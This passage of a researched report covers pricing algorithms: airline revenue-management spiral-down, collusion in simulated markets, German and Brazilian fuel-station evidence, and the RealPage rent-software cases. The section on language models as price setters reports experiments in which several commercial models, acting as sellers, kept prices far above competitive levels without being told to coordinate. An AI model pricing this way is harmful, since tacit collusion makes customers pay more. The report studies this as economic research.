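| Hybrid instead of traditional forecasting, four airlines | +1.7% for the airline that switched |

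The 16% loss includes the fare cuts themselves, which would have reduced revenue under any system, so it is weak evidence about the software. It also isn't independent evidence of the size of the loss. Airlines had told researchers that simplification cost them about a sixth of their revenue, and Dar adjusted the simulated fares and travelers until the results were realistic. Earlier versions of the simulation gave losses between 12.9% and 20.5%.

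The gain from hybrid forecasting is a better guide to what the wrong assumption cost. The 1.7% figure from the four-airline version is probably more realistic, because the system had to estimate from bookings how willing people were to pay more, as a real one would. In the two-airline version, Dar gave the system this information. Part of the gain came from competitors, and in the two-airline version the other airline lost 0.4%.

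Whether the traditional system did harm, and how much, depends on what it is compared with. It cost its owner around 2% of revenue compared with a better forecast, but raised revenue by nearly 19% compared with having no system. That gain was much larger than under the old fares, because closing the cheap fares was now almost the only way to get anyone to pay more. Gorin and Belobaba (2004), in *Revenue management performance in a low-fare airline environment*, used the same simulator and similarly found that a new low-fare airline cut the established airlines' revenue, but that both sides still benefited substantially from revenue management.

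Mistaken models can also push ticket prices up. For example, Dar found that systems that forecast demand separately for every complete journey, including connections, tended to overestimate high-fare demand and turn away too many cheap bookings.

Airlines used imperfect fixes in the meantime. In a FlightGlobal article from around 2004, the consultant Scot Hornick described airlines hiring more analysts to overrule their systems by hand, even as they cut jobs elsewhere. Other airlines were "tricking" their systems into closing cheap fares by feeding them biased forecasts or false seat numbers. Hornick thought these tricks had raised revenue but had unwanted side effects.

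The problem is still current. *Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand* (2025) describes spiral-down as a harmful effect of models that treat fare classes as independent. Amadeus, which sells software to airlines, has developed a forecasting method that uses an AI model to learn patterns a classical forecast misses. But greater accuracy may not be enough to stop the loop, since the airline in Kleywegt and colleagues' example also used a good forecasting method but applied it to the wrong quantity.

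### Borenstein's search for the missing profits

US airlines lost $59 billion on domestic flights between 1979 and 2009, in 2009 dollars. They lost $10 billion from 1979 to 1989, made $5 billion in the 1990s and then lost $54 billion from 2000 to 2009. Borenstein (2011) tried to find out why in *On the Persistent Financial Losses of U.S. Airlines*.

Borenstein, an economist who had worked on airline deregulation, considered taxes, fuel, weak demand and competition from low-cost airlines as explanations for the airlines' losses. Taxes rose as a share of the ticket price, but mostly because fares fell. Fuel was expensive in the last few years, yet airlines had also lost money in 13 of the 19 years from 1986 to 2004, when fuel was fairly cheap. Demand was a better explanation for the losses after 2000. It fell by about 20% between 2000 and 2002, following the September 11 attacks, and was still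 below its 2000 level in 2009.

The other main explanation was the older airlines' higher costs. Borenstein found that, after adjusting for flight length, they spent about 40% more than low-cost airlines to fly each seat a mile. The gap had existed for years, but the premium the older airlines could charge had shrunk by more than 60% over 20 years.

Borenstein mentions revenue management once in the paper, and not as a cause of losses. The share of seats filled rose from 71% in 2000 to 81% in 2009, which he thought was likely due to "improving yield management technologies". That is plausible, particularly since the rise had begun around 1990, when most of the old ticket conditions were still in place. But selling too many cheap tickets also fills planes. When one airline in Dar's four-airline simulation switched to hybrid forecasting, its planes became slightly emptier and its revenue went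 up. In the two-airline version, its planes became slightly fuller. The share of seats filled is therefore a poor test of whether a system is underpricing.

Borenstein's measure of demand has a similar weakness. Nobody can observe demand directly, so he inferred it from fares and traffic, assuming that a 1% rise in fares loses 1% of traffic. The measure is then fares multiplied by traffic, which is roughly the airlines' passenger revenue. If a booking system sold $150 tickets to people who would have paid $400, revenue would fall and the measure would show weaker demand. The attacks clearly reduced demand, and no software is needed to explain the drop in 2001 and 2002. But some of the "weak demand" later in the decade could have been underpricing, and this method can't show how much.

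### How large the loss could have been

In 2008 and 2009 together, US passenger airlines took in $270 billion and lost $14 billion, including their international flights. If better forecasting had raised all of that revenue by 1.7% to 2.6%, as in Dar's simulations, the airlines would have earned roughly $4.6 billion to $7 billion more, or about a third to a half of their losses.

The true figure was probably lower. Some airlines were already correcting their systems by hand, and many routes still had ticket conditions that kept customers who would pay more from buying the cheaper fares. An airline that improves its forecast also takes some revenue from its rivals, so the industry as a whole gains less than the simulated airline did. Even by the high estimate, spiral-down explains at most half of the losses, but the sum is still large, and spiral-down was missing from the list of possible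 causes.

Measuring the effect at a working airline would give better evidence, but Dar warns that this is very hard because competitors, schedules and fares keep changing. *Assessing the Impact* (2021) describes a similar attempt at Air Canada, which introduced a new demand forecast on some routes. Researchers planned to compare revenue on those routes with revenue on other routes, but the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted flights and revenue so badly that they could not assess the result. They did publish a test of their method on simulated data.

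### Inside a working airline

*Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) examines how a large, unnamed US airline sets its prices. The airline gave the researchers its pricing code, its internal forecasts and two years of data on nearly 300,000 domestic flights. The code had hardly changed in 25 years. It prices each flight separately, ignoring competitors' fares and the possibility that customers might switch to another flight. It also treats all future demand as if it would arrive at once, even though the program will run again the next day. The researchers conclude that these shortcuts tend to make the code undervalue the remaining seats and price them too low.

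Airline staff both add to the problem and correct for it. One department chooses the list of possible fares, and another forecasts demand. By the forecasters' own estimates, the lowest fares on the list were too low in 98% of cases, meaning that a higher price would have lost so few customers that revenue would have risen. The program can still offer those fares when a flight has plenty of empty seats.

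The forecasters know this, so they exaggerate demand to make the program hold back more seats. Their forecasts averaged 15% above actual sales, and the gap peaked at nearly 25% several weeks before departure. By the same estimates, prices were still too low on 38% of flights after this correction. An investigator who looked only at the code would expect much lower prices than passengers paid, and the forecasts alone might make the airline seem bad at forecasting.

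Hortaçsu and colleagues also calculated that, on routes where the airline had no nonstop competitor, pricing its seats perfectly over time would raise its revenue by 14%. Leisure travelers would be better off too, because the exaggerated forecasts make early tickets too expensive, but business travelers would pay more for late ones. The 14% reflects the combined effect of all the airline's shortcuts, compared with an ideal that no airline can compute across its whole network, so it is not an estimate of spiral-down.

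A live experiment shows that smaller errors can be measured. Cohen, Jacquillat and colleagues (2023), in *Managing Airfares Under Competition*, worked with a large international airline that, like most others, normally matched its competitors' lowest fares even when its own flights were better. It based all its other fares on the lowest one. The researchers randomly chose 22 long-haul markets in which the airline had the better flights and raised its lowest fares there by 5%. They did this in half of the markets for four weeks and then in the other half, and compared the results with similar routes where nothing had changed.

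Revenue rose by 0.26 standard deviations, with no loss of sales or market share. The airline sold fewer tickets early and more later, when fares were higher. It had been selling its better flights too cheaply at first, and its revenue management software had not compensated by raising fares later. The gain disappeared in some kinds of market, such as less busy destinations. The experiment did not change the forecasting software, so it can't show whether spiral-down was also happening, but an airline could test a new forecast in the same way.

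## Pricing programs in simulated markets and at fuel stations

Spiral-down leads an airline to charge too little, but pricing programs can also lead sellers to charge too much. Economists have produced this result many times in simulated markets, where they can see every price and rerun the market with different software, but it is harder to find in a real market. Some of the best evidence comes from fuel stations, because they sell nearly identical products, display their prices publicly and can change them several times a day.

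### Two programs that learned to charge more

Interest in the subject grew quickly after *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), in which Emilio Calvano and three other economists let two programs set the prices of two competing sellers. The sellers' products were similar but not identical, so a seller that raised its price lost only some of its customers. The programs could not communicate, and they learned only from past prices and their own profits.

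The economists compared the results with two prices. At the competitive price, neither seller could earn more by changing its own price alone. At the monopoly price, the two sellers together earn as much as possible, as in a perfect cartel. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), a later study based on the same market, puts the competitive price at about 1.47 and the monopoly price at about 1.93 when each item costs 1 to make.

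Both programs used Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each program chose from a grid of 15 prices, which ran from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. It kept a table with an entry for every price it could charge in every situation, where a situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous round. With 15 prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. After every round, the program corrected the entry it had just used:

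new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit this round + γ × best entry in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets, and γ sets how much future profits count. Because of γ, a price cut that pays well today can still have a low entry, since it may lead to both sellers charging little. The programs chose many prices at random at first and fewer over time.

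Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with an index:

profit index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0% under normal competition and 100% in a perfect cartel. In their main experiments it ended up between 70% and 90%.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both returned to roughly the old level. Economists call this response punishment. It is the usual mark of collusion, because it means each seller keeps its price up to avoid losing money later.

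### Objections to the experiment

Calvano's programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on their prices. At one price an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, consider Q-learning too slow for a live market. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face rivals it had never trained against. When other researchers tested this, collusion broke down. According to Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, collusion lasts only if the researcher carefully chooses what the program remembers, how much it values future profits and how often it experiments.

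Some economists doubt that the programs really punish price cuts. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) describes the dispute. One study found that programs punished price increases as well as cuts, which is hard to explain if the punishment is meant to protect a high price. Other researchers think prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting before they discover that undercutting is profitable. Customers pay the same in both cases, but if the cause is poor learning, better software might fix the problem.

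Both sellers in Calvano's main experiments also ran the same program with the same settings, while real competitors would each tune their own. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) simulated this tuning as a game between two designers. Each designer chose how fast a program learned, how often it experimented and how much it valued future profits, with ten possible values for each. This gave each designer 1,000 options, and the researchers ran all one million combinations 40 times, with 40,000 rounds per run.

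Carissimo and colleagues then looked for combinations of settings in which neither designer could earn more by changing settings alone. They found only one, and its prices were erratic and only slightly above the competitive level. Prices rose much higher in some of the combinations that were best for the two sellers jointly. But those combinations required different settings for the two programs, and at least one designer could have earned more by switching to other settings. The researchers conclude that strong collusion requires designers to cooperate. This is less reassuring if competitors buy their software from the same vendor, which can choose the settings for all of them. Normann and colleagues cite work by the economist Joseph Harrington arguing that competitors often do share a vendor.

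The timing of price changes also affects whether programs collude. Calvano's programs changed their prices at the same moment in every round, but real sellers change theirs at different times. Conjeaud and colleagues let two Q-learning programs update at random times and varied the chance that both would update together. Programs with no memory of past prices, and programs that knew only the rival's average price since their own last update, colluded only when they usually updated together. Programs that could see the rival's current price colluded almost regardless of timing.

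Fuel prices offer a rough comparison. Since 2001, a law in Western Australia has required fuel stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day, to help drivers compare them. According to Conjeaud and colleagues, most academic evidence suggests that prices rose as a result. Germany also publishes current fuel prices but lets stations change them at any time, and its policy seems to have strengthened competition. These studies are about transparency rules, so they provide little direct evidence about software. However, a pricing program at a German station has access to its rivals' current prices, and collusion persisted most in the simulation under that condition.

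### Programs that ignore their competitors

Many companies use a simpler method than Q-learning. The program fits a demand curve to its own past prices and sales, charges the price that would earn the most on that curve, adds the result to its records and repeats. Baek and colleagues studied what happens when every seller does this and leaves competitors' prices out of the curve. The omission is realistic, since the large US airline studied by Hortaçsu and colleagues also ignored competitors' fares when pricing its seats.

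An example with two imaginary stores shows why the omission matters. The stores have no costs, and each sells 12 − 3p + r items a day, where p is its own price and r is the other store's price. If one store raises its price by $1 alone, it loses three sales a day, but if both raise their prices by $1, each loses only two. The competitive price is $2.40, and a cartel would charge $3.00.

Now suppose the two stores' prices have always risen and fallen together. In each store's records, a $1 increase goes with only two fewer sales, so customers look less sensitive to price than they are. The program fits the demand curve 12 − 2p and charges $3.00, the cartel price, without reacting to the other store or punishing it.

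Prices can begin to move together by accident. Baek and colleagues assume that each seller starts with a period of random prices, chosen independently. If two stores both start at around $2, their programs will calculate that this is too low and raise prices at about the same time. The records then contain a shared increase, which makes customers look less sensitive to price, and both programs raise their prices again.

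In the simplest version of the model, both sellers start from the same average price. If that price is $2.00, it climbs to $3.00. If it is between $2.40 and $3.00, it stays where it is, and if it is above $3.00, it falls to $3.00. The sellers don't need to start at the same price. With two sellers, at least a quarter of all possible pairs of starting prices lead to prices above the competitive level. Baek and colleagues also simulated sellers using data from the Boston rental market, and the effect appeared quickly.

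This loop resembles spiral-down, but an airline loses money from spiral-down and has a reason to look for the cause. The stores earn more because of their mistake, so neither has much reason to look for it.

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) reports that sellers that ignore their competitors end up at competitive prices if they never stop experimenting. Each seller experiments by adding random changes to its price. If the changes remain large enough, they break the link between the sellers' prices, and the programs no longer mistake a shared price increase for low price sensitivity among customers. If the changes shrink over time, the result depends on chance. Three runs of the same simulation, with two sellers and 10,000 rounds, ended near the competitive price, near the collusive price and somewhere in between.

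Wu and Zeevi also found that a seller whose model includes rivals' prices earns more than one whose model ignores them, and that prices become competitive once a seller of the first kind is present. Companies would therefore have a reason to stop ignoring rivals' prices, but they would first have to notice the mistake. Experimenting indefinitely also costs money, so a real company might well stop too early.

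Watching rivals' prices makes the market more competitive in this model, but it helped programs collude in Conjeaud and colleagues' simulation. Watching competitors can therefore raise or lower prices, as with the airlines' fast fare data.

### Language models as price setters

Companies can now also use a language model to set prices. In 2024, researchers led by Sara Fish had GPT-4 set prices in Calvano's two-seller market. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few dozen rounds, which greatly weakens the objection about slow learning. The results were sensitive to seemingly harmless changes in how the instructions were worded, and the model's written plans often included concerns about price wars.

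Lee tested whether such collusion depends on every seller using the same model. Each of the four sellers in the market used the cheapest model from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) or DeepSeek, with reasoning off or at its minimum. Lee instructed each model to maximize long-run profit and did not mention undercutting or coordination. In every round, the model received the prices of the last 20 rounds, its own sales and profits, and a short note it had written to itself. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times, with 200 rounds per run.

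With four sellers, collusion should be harder to sustain. At the monopoly price, each seller earns 0.20 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others hold theirs earns 0.34, and the others' profits fall to 0.08. Even so, the profit index reached 79% when all four sellers used Claude and 72% when all four used Gemini. With DeepSeek, it reached 24%.

GPT markets had no collusive profit, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. A regulator that looked only at profits might see nothing wrong in a market where customers pay more than a cartel would charge.

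Mixing the models did not by itself reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive than single-model markets of the models they contained. Markets that included Claude were less collusive, because Claude started with lower prices and cut them when its rivals did. Only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Another recent study, by Keppo and colleagues, found that more sellers and more varied models can reduce the risk of collusion, so the question isn't settled.

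In mixed markets, DeepSeek sellers earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini raised the price and kept it high, while the others charged a few cents less and took its customers. An investigator who blamed the program that led the price increases would therefore blame a seller that earned less than the DeepSeek and Claude sellers.

All four were small, cheap models that did little or no reasoning. Because they differed from one another, the results may not hold for a company that uses a stronger model or different instructions.

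### German fuel stations

Pricing software became widely available to German fuel stations in 2017, but there was no public record of which stations used it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) therefore infers adoption from each station's prices. A program can react faster than a manager and make more small changes, so a station's pricing pattern should change when it adopts one. The paper tests for structural breaks, dates when a pattern changes abruptly and stays changed. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software became widely available, which suggests that they indicate adoption.

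The method almost certainly still misclassifies some stations. Random errors would make adopters and non-adopters look more alike, so the software's effect would look smaller than it is. A change in a town's competition for some other reason would be a more serious problem, because it could alter both the pattern of price changes and the stations' margins.

Stations also choose whether to adopt the software, and one might do so because its neighborhood is growing, which could raise its margins anyway. The economists therefore used adoption by the station's headquarters as an instrumental variable, meaning a factor that makes a station more likely to adopt but should not affect its margins in any other way. When a chain decides to use the software, each of its stations becomes more likely to get it, whatever is happening locally. The economists estimated the software's effect using only the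 differences in adoption that came from headquarters' decisions.

That removes much of the problem, but it assumes that a chain changed nothing else that affects prices when it bought the software. If the chain also hired a new pricing team or started a loyalty program then, some of the effect of those changes would look like an effect of the software.

Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with competitors. In markets with two stations, they rose only if both adopted pricing programs. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose 30% when all of them adopted the programs, according to the Marketing Science Institute's notice of a talk by Daniel Ershov, one of the study's four economists (MSI, 2024).

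| Stations in the local market | Adopters | Margins |
|---|---|---|
| One | The only station | No increase |
| Two | One of the two | No increase |
| Two | Both | Increase |

A 30% higher margin adds little to what each driver pays. If a station's margin was 8 cents a liter, for example, it would rise by 2.4 cents, which adds €1.20 to the price of filling a 50-liter tank. Drivers could hardly notice that increase when oil prices move pump prices by more from month to month.

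The contrast between these markets is more informative than the 30% alone, because it suggests that the software changed how stations competed. Margins rose only when the stations competing with each other both had the software. If it had only forecast demand better, for instance by predicting when drivers would be less sensitive to price, a station with no competitors should have benefited at least as much as one with a rival across the road, because it can raise its price without losing customers to a rival. A station that adopted alone in a two-station market should also have benefited, but margins did not rise at either kind of station.

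The same contrast also weakens some explanations that have nothing to do with software. If stations had adopted the software mainly where business was already improving, margins should also have risen at single adopters and at stations without competitors, but they rose only where both rivals adopted it. Stations without competitors may already have been charging as much as they could, so better forecasts added little, but that would not explain why a single adopter in a two-station market gained nothing.

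Several mechanisms could explain the change in how the stations competed. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, as Calvano's did. They may instead have matched each other's prices so quickly that cutting prices no longer attracted customers, which requires no learning. Both stations may also have had the same software supplier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), an article about the same research, discusses the possibility that a software supplier could help its customers coordinate.

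Margins did not rise when only one of two stations adopted a pricing program, which fits less well with the idea that a single fast seller can keep a slower rival's prices up.

Few other studies have examined real markets. *AI and collusion* (2026), an overview by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), lists only the German study and a study of online sellers as real-world evidence, and describes the field as having "no overall consensus".

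### Brazil's Aprix case

Aprix, a program made by Intelprice, recommends prices to Brazilian fuel stations. *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (Oliveira Neto, 2026) describes a company brochure that used game theory to explain how a price war can leave every station worse off, then presented the software as a way to avoid that outcome. In webinars, Intelprice told stations that "lowering price almost never pays off" and urged them to resist doing so.

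The investigation began with a newspaper article about the startup, published in January 2021, rather than with complaints from drivers. The day after publication, somebody anonymously sent the article to CADE, Brazil's competition authority. After an inquiry of more than three years, CADE opened formal proceedings in November 2024 against the startup and a fuel retailers' union that had allegedly recommended the program to its members. CADE stressed at the time that using pricing algorithms is not illegal in itself.

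Aprix collected pump prices from public sources across Brazil and combined them with each client's own costs, prices and sales. By June 2022 it was monitoring more than 20,000 stations. It recommended a price to each client every day, subject to the station manager's approval. The authority worried that one company was receiving private data from many competing stations while advising all of them on prices.

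Accounts differ on whether competitors' confidential data influenced those recommendations. Oliveira Neto writes that Aprix used competitors' public prices but not their confidential sales or margins. Wolters Kluwer's *When AI Prices, Who Is Liable?* (2026) reports that the program's databases also contained confidential data from competitors. Both could be true if Aprix stored every client's data but used it only to advise the client it came from.

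CADE's economists compared Aprix's clients with other stations in the same towns, using weekly prices from January 2015 to May 2022. Oliveira Neto gives the results of their study, Technical Note 16/2024:

| Fuel | Estimated increase per liter | Share of earlier price |
|---|---|---|
| Gasoline | R$0.02 to R$0.03 | 0.5% to 0.8% |
| Ethanol | R$0.02 to R$0.03 | 0.7% to 1.1% |
| Diesel | R$0.01 to R$0.04 | 0.3% to 1.3% |
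| Compressed natural gas | No consistent effect | – |

For gasoline, this adds R$1 to R$1.50 to a 50-liter tank, or about 20 to 30 US cents. The economists called the effect "low". The Brazilian effect is closer to the German one than it looks, because the German figure is a percentage of the margin and the Brazilian figure is a percentage of the full price. If fuel costs €1.40 a liter, the hypothetical German station's extra 2.4 cents raises the price by 1.7%.

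The increases were statistically significant, but the economists declined to conclude that Aprix had caused them. They wrote that higher average prices at client stations do not imply causality because "other factors can influence the prices charged". They also warned that the results could change significantly if their assumptions were wrong, including the assumption that, without Aprix, prices at client stations would have followed the same path as prices at the other stations.

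That assumption was hard to defend because the economists did not know when each station had started using the program. They used early 2020 as the starting date for all of them because Aprix's client base reportedly grew by 500% that year. But the Covid-19 pandemic reached Brazil at almost the same time. If the stations that bought the software were more often on commuter routes, for example, the sudden drop in driving could have affected their prices differently from those of their neighbors. The estimates would then have included that difference as an effect of the software. For natural gas, the estimated effect was positive in some versions of the model and negative in others, which the economists attributed to a small sample with many gaps.

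Other weaknesses in the method could have made the effect look too small. A station that became a client in 2021 counts as a user from early 2020, so the average includes months in which it had no software. The comparison also leaves out any price increases that neighboring stations copied from Aprix's clients. The true effect could be larger than the estimate, or zero.

Oliveira Neto adds that higher prices might reflect more precise pricing by each station rather than coordination. Economists could test this as in the German study, by comparing Aprix clients whose rivals also use the software with those whose rivals don't.

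CADE settled with Intelprice in April 2026. The company acknowledged its involvement in the conduct, agreed to pay about R$70,800 (US$13,600) and gave CADE its source code. It must keep competing clients' data and pricing strategies separate and notify CADE when its clients reach a 20% share of the market in any town. It may not require clients to follow its recommendations, and it promised to sign no new contracts until these measures were in place. The settlement did not require Intelprice to redesign the algorithm, and CADE never ruled on whether the program had caused collusion.

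In May 2026 CADE's investigators recommended closing the case against the union for lack of evidence, according to MLex's *Probe of Minaspetro's fuel pricing software should be closed, Brazil CADE says* (2026). In June CADE assigned the case to a member of its Tribunal, which makes the final decision.

Investigators in this case named the software from the start, unlike in most diffuse harms, largely because its maker had advertised its purpose. Proving what it did was harder. Wolters Kluwer reports that an official who worked on the case said such programs are so opaque that regulators struggle to establish what they do, for whom and with what data. CADE is considering whether companies should bear some of the burden of proof in future cases.

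### Managers who can say no

Aprix's clients could reject its recommendations, and people with that choice may not go along with a collusive program. Normann and colleagues tested this in a laboratory by pairing 300 participants as competing sellers. Each pair sold to 60 simulated customers, who bought from the cheaper seller at any price up to 4. If both charged 4, each earned 120 a round. A seller who cut the price to 3 took all the customers and earned 180, but only until the other seller responded.

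The researchers offered some participants a program that had already learned to collude. It charged 4, dropped to 1 after a price cut, and returned to 4 once both sellers had charged 1 for a round. One group could let the program set all their prices for a whole game, a second could accept or overrule each price it recommended, and a third had no program. Across five games, 45% to 86% of the participants who could use the program did so, depending on the game and the group. They knew it could raise their profits.

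By the last game, prices were higher in the group without the program than in either group that had it. Participants had overridden the program or undercut rivals who used it, and many had stopped using it. So a program that colludes perfectly with copies of itself can lower prices when people decide whether to use it.

This experiment is a reason to doubt that collusion seen in simulations will appear wherever companies buy pricing software. It doesn't contradict the German study, in which margins rose after both stations had adopted the software. A fuel station may also keep a program for years, and its manager has other work besides looking for chances to undercut the station across the road.

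### What the code and the prices leave open

Simulations prove general causation, in that pricing programs can sustain prices above the competitive level without an agreement, and in several different ways. They can't show that this happened in a given town, because the result depends on details that outsiders seldom know, such as whether the program keeps experimenting, whether it has access to rivals' current prices and whether one vendor chose the settings for every seller.

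The German data have the opposite gap. They are good evidence that the software raised margins where both competitors used it, but they contain only the stations' prices, with no record of why the programs set them.

What a regulator should do depends on those reasons. Separating clients' data, as CADE required, could lower prices if stations were coordinating through a shared vendor's data, but would do little if the cause was fast matching of public prices. Economists could now compare prices at Aprix's clients and at other stations before and after the company made the changes. The data separation might not fully explain any difference they found, because the settlement also required a compliance program, which may have changed the advice stations received from Aprix's staff.

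## Rent-setting and hotel-pricing software in the courts

Aprix advised competing fuel stations in Brazil on their prices. RealPage, a Texas company, does much the same for American landlords on a far larger scale. By its own estimate, it controls at least 80% of the market for software that prices apartments. Renters began suing RealPage and its clients in 2022, and the US government followed in 2024. Lawyers and economists have studied the software closely since then, but no court seems to have decided whether it raised anyone's rent.

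### How the software chose a rent

RealPage's main pricing program was YieldStar, which it later developed into AI Revenue Management (AIRM). In 2017 it bought a competing program, Lease Rent Options (LRO), which relies mostly on information landlords enter about their competitors. The Department of Justice and ten states describe YieldStar and AIRM in detail in their complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). RealPage settled before trial, so no court has tested their account.

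Every night, the two programs collected data on each client's leases, including the rent after discounts, the lease length and whether the tenant had renewed. They also recorded how many people had visited or applied. Landlords used the programs for about 3 million apartments, but RealPage had data on more than 16 million, because landlords who bought some of its other products shared their data too. A landlord can look up a competitor's advertised rents online, but not what existing tenants pay when they renew.

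To recommend a rent for one type of apartment in a building, such as its one-bedrooms, the software went through these steps:

1. It chose comparable buildings nearby and calculated the range of rents that their tenants actually paid.
2. It forecast how many apartments would become vacant and how many leases the building would sign.
3. It recommended a new rent if the building was signing more or fewer leases than forecast, or if rents at the comparable buildings had moved.
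4. It estimated how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent, partly from competitors' leases, and used the result to decide how large the change should be.

Much of this is ordinary revenue management, and a landlord could use it to compete harder. The government objected to the use of competitors' private data and to rules that worked in only one direction. The software could recommend a rent above the range from the first step but not below it, so it would not advise a landlord with many empty apartments to undercut the cheapest comparable building. If too many leases were due to end in the same month, it recommended higher rents for new leases ending then, but it never recommended lower rents for leases ending in a quiet month.

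New buildings have few records, so the software used data from similar buildings. If it used the same buildings' data for two competitors, it would estimate similar demand for both and recommend similar rents.

### Pressure to accept

Landlords could refuse a recommendation, but RealPage made refusing more work than accepting. Each morning, a property manager could accept all the recommended rents at once. To reject them, the manager had to go through them one at a time and give a business reason for each. A RealPage adviser usually reviewed the reasons and could take a disagreement to the manager's boss.

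Landlords could also have the software accept its own recommendations automatically, by default for changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. RealPage trained its advisers to suggest that reluctant clients turn this feature on with a limit of 0%, at which it would accept nothing. The adviser then only had to persuade the client to raise the limit.

RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the final rent is within 1% of it. By that measure, landlords accepted 40% to 50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. The Department of Justice prefers a 5% threshold, which more than 85% of final rents met. That figure is weaker evidence of the software's influence than it looks, because recommended rents probably changed little on most days, and a manager who ignored the software and kept yesterday's rent could easily end up within 5%.

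Even a manager who rejected every recommendation could not avoid the software completely. After the manager set a rent for all the one-bedrooms, for example, the program adjusted it for each apartment, again using competitors' data.

### Estimates of the overcharge

Rent-setting software could raise rents by responding sooner to growth in demand. It could also recommend the rents that a single owner of all its clients' buildings would charge. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to separate these effects using rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 in 50 metropolitan areas. They used press releases, archived surveys and social media to work out which management companies used pricing software and when they adopted it.

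One study of rent-setting software first used difference-in-differences to compare buildings that had adopted it with similar buildings nearby that had not. Adopters charged lower rents and had fewer empty apartments during the recession of 2008 to 2010, then charged higher rents and had more empty apartments during the recovery from 2014 to 2016. Coordinating landlords would have no reason to cut rents faster than everyone else in a recession, so the recession rent cuts are good evidence that the software followed demand more closely than managers did.

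Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighborhoods and found that where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Stronger demand would also have raised rents, but it should have filled the apartments. Higher running costs in those neighborhoods could still explain the pattern, so the economists used a more formal test.

For this test, the economists estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments. If a typical building raises its rent by 1%, it loses 3.26% of its renters. If all the buildings in the data raise their rents by 1%, they lose only 1.30%, because renters have fewer places to go. From estimates like these, they calculated the markup over cost that landlords would charge if each maximized its own profit, and the markup if all users of a program maximized their joint profit.

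Subtracting a markup from the actual rent gives an implied cost. Suppose an apartment rents for $1,500. If landlords compete, the markup is about $460 and the cost $1,040. If they price jointly, the markup might be $485 and the cost $1,015. Nobody outside the company knows the true cost, but unexpected changes in it, such as a rise in repair bills, should not depend on how many similar apartments are nearby. The test checks which assumption produces implied costs that better fit this condition.

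From 2009 to 2017, a model of joint pricing fit the data better than a model of competition, both among RealPage's users and, separately, among LRO's. The test showed no significant sign that the two groups coordinated with each other. For the period after RealPage bought LRO, the test could not distinguish full coordination among all of RealPage's clients from competition.

| Estimate | Extra rent per apartment per month |
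|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim, 2009 | $14 |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, 2019 | $25 |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, 2019, if all RealPage clients had priced jointly | $53 |
| Council of Economic Advisers, 2023 | $70 |

Across 4.2 million apartments, $25 a month comes to about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year. (The paper gives $1.5 billion, which doesn't match its own monthly figure.)

The test only picks the better of two explanations, and both could be wrong. Rents can look as though landlords set them jointly even if the landlords never agreed to anything. According to Calder-Wang and Kim, a program that ignores competitors' reactions or misreads its data could underestimate how sensitive renters are to price. The same mistake raised prices in simulations by Baek and colleagues. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to RealPage's code, so they can't say what produced the pattern.

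The last figure in the table comes from *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers. It estimates that RealPage's users overcharged tenants by 4% of rent, or $3.8 billion in 2023. Citing an earlier draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper, the council assumed, without testing, that landlords coordinated. It then calculated how much lower rents would be if they stopped.

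The council's result depends heavily on two numbers from Calder-Wang and Kim's draft, which measure how sensitive renters are to rent increases at one building and across the market. Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised both. In a simplified example where one program covers a fifth of a city's apartments and the rent is $1,800, the council's formula gives an overcharge of about $64 with the old numbers and $109 with the new ones, so the revision widens the gap between the two studies. The gap probably exists because the council studied a later year, when rents were higher, and used citywide averages instead of data on individual buildings.

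Both estimates could be too low because they leave out rent increases by landlords who didn't use the software but followed their neighbors. They could also include costs that the software didn't cause. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) warns that if landlords would coordinate without the software, the cost should not be attributed to it.

The government's complaint gives some reason to think that direct contact between landlords may explain the joint pricing. It describes landlords who phoned each other every week to ask about rents. In September 2020, a manager at the landlord Camden asked several competitors about their renewal increases, and Camden then decided to raise its own limit on renewal increases to match one of them. But Calder-Wang and Kim found joint pricing only among users of the same program, and phone calls between landlords would not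 naturally be limited to those users. This suggests that the cause was the software or the meetings RealPage held for its users.

### The case that shared data lowers rents

In *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, Doane, Froeb and colleagues consider the overcharge too small to fit the government's account. They put Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate at about 1.5% of rent, far below what cartels typically add to prices, and attribute the small overcharge to the nature of apartments.

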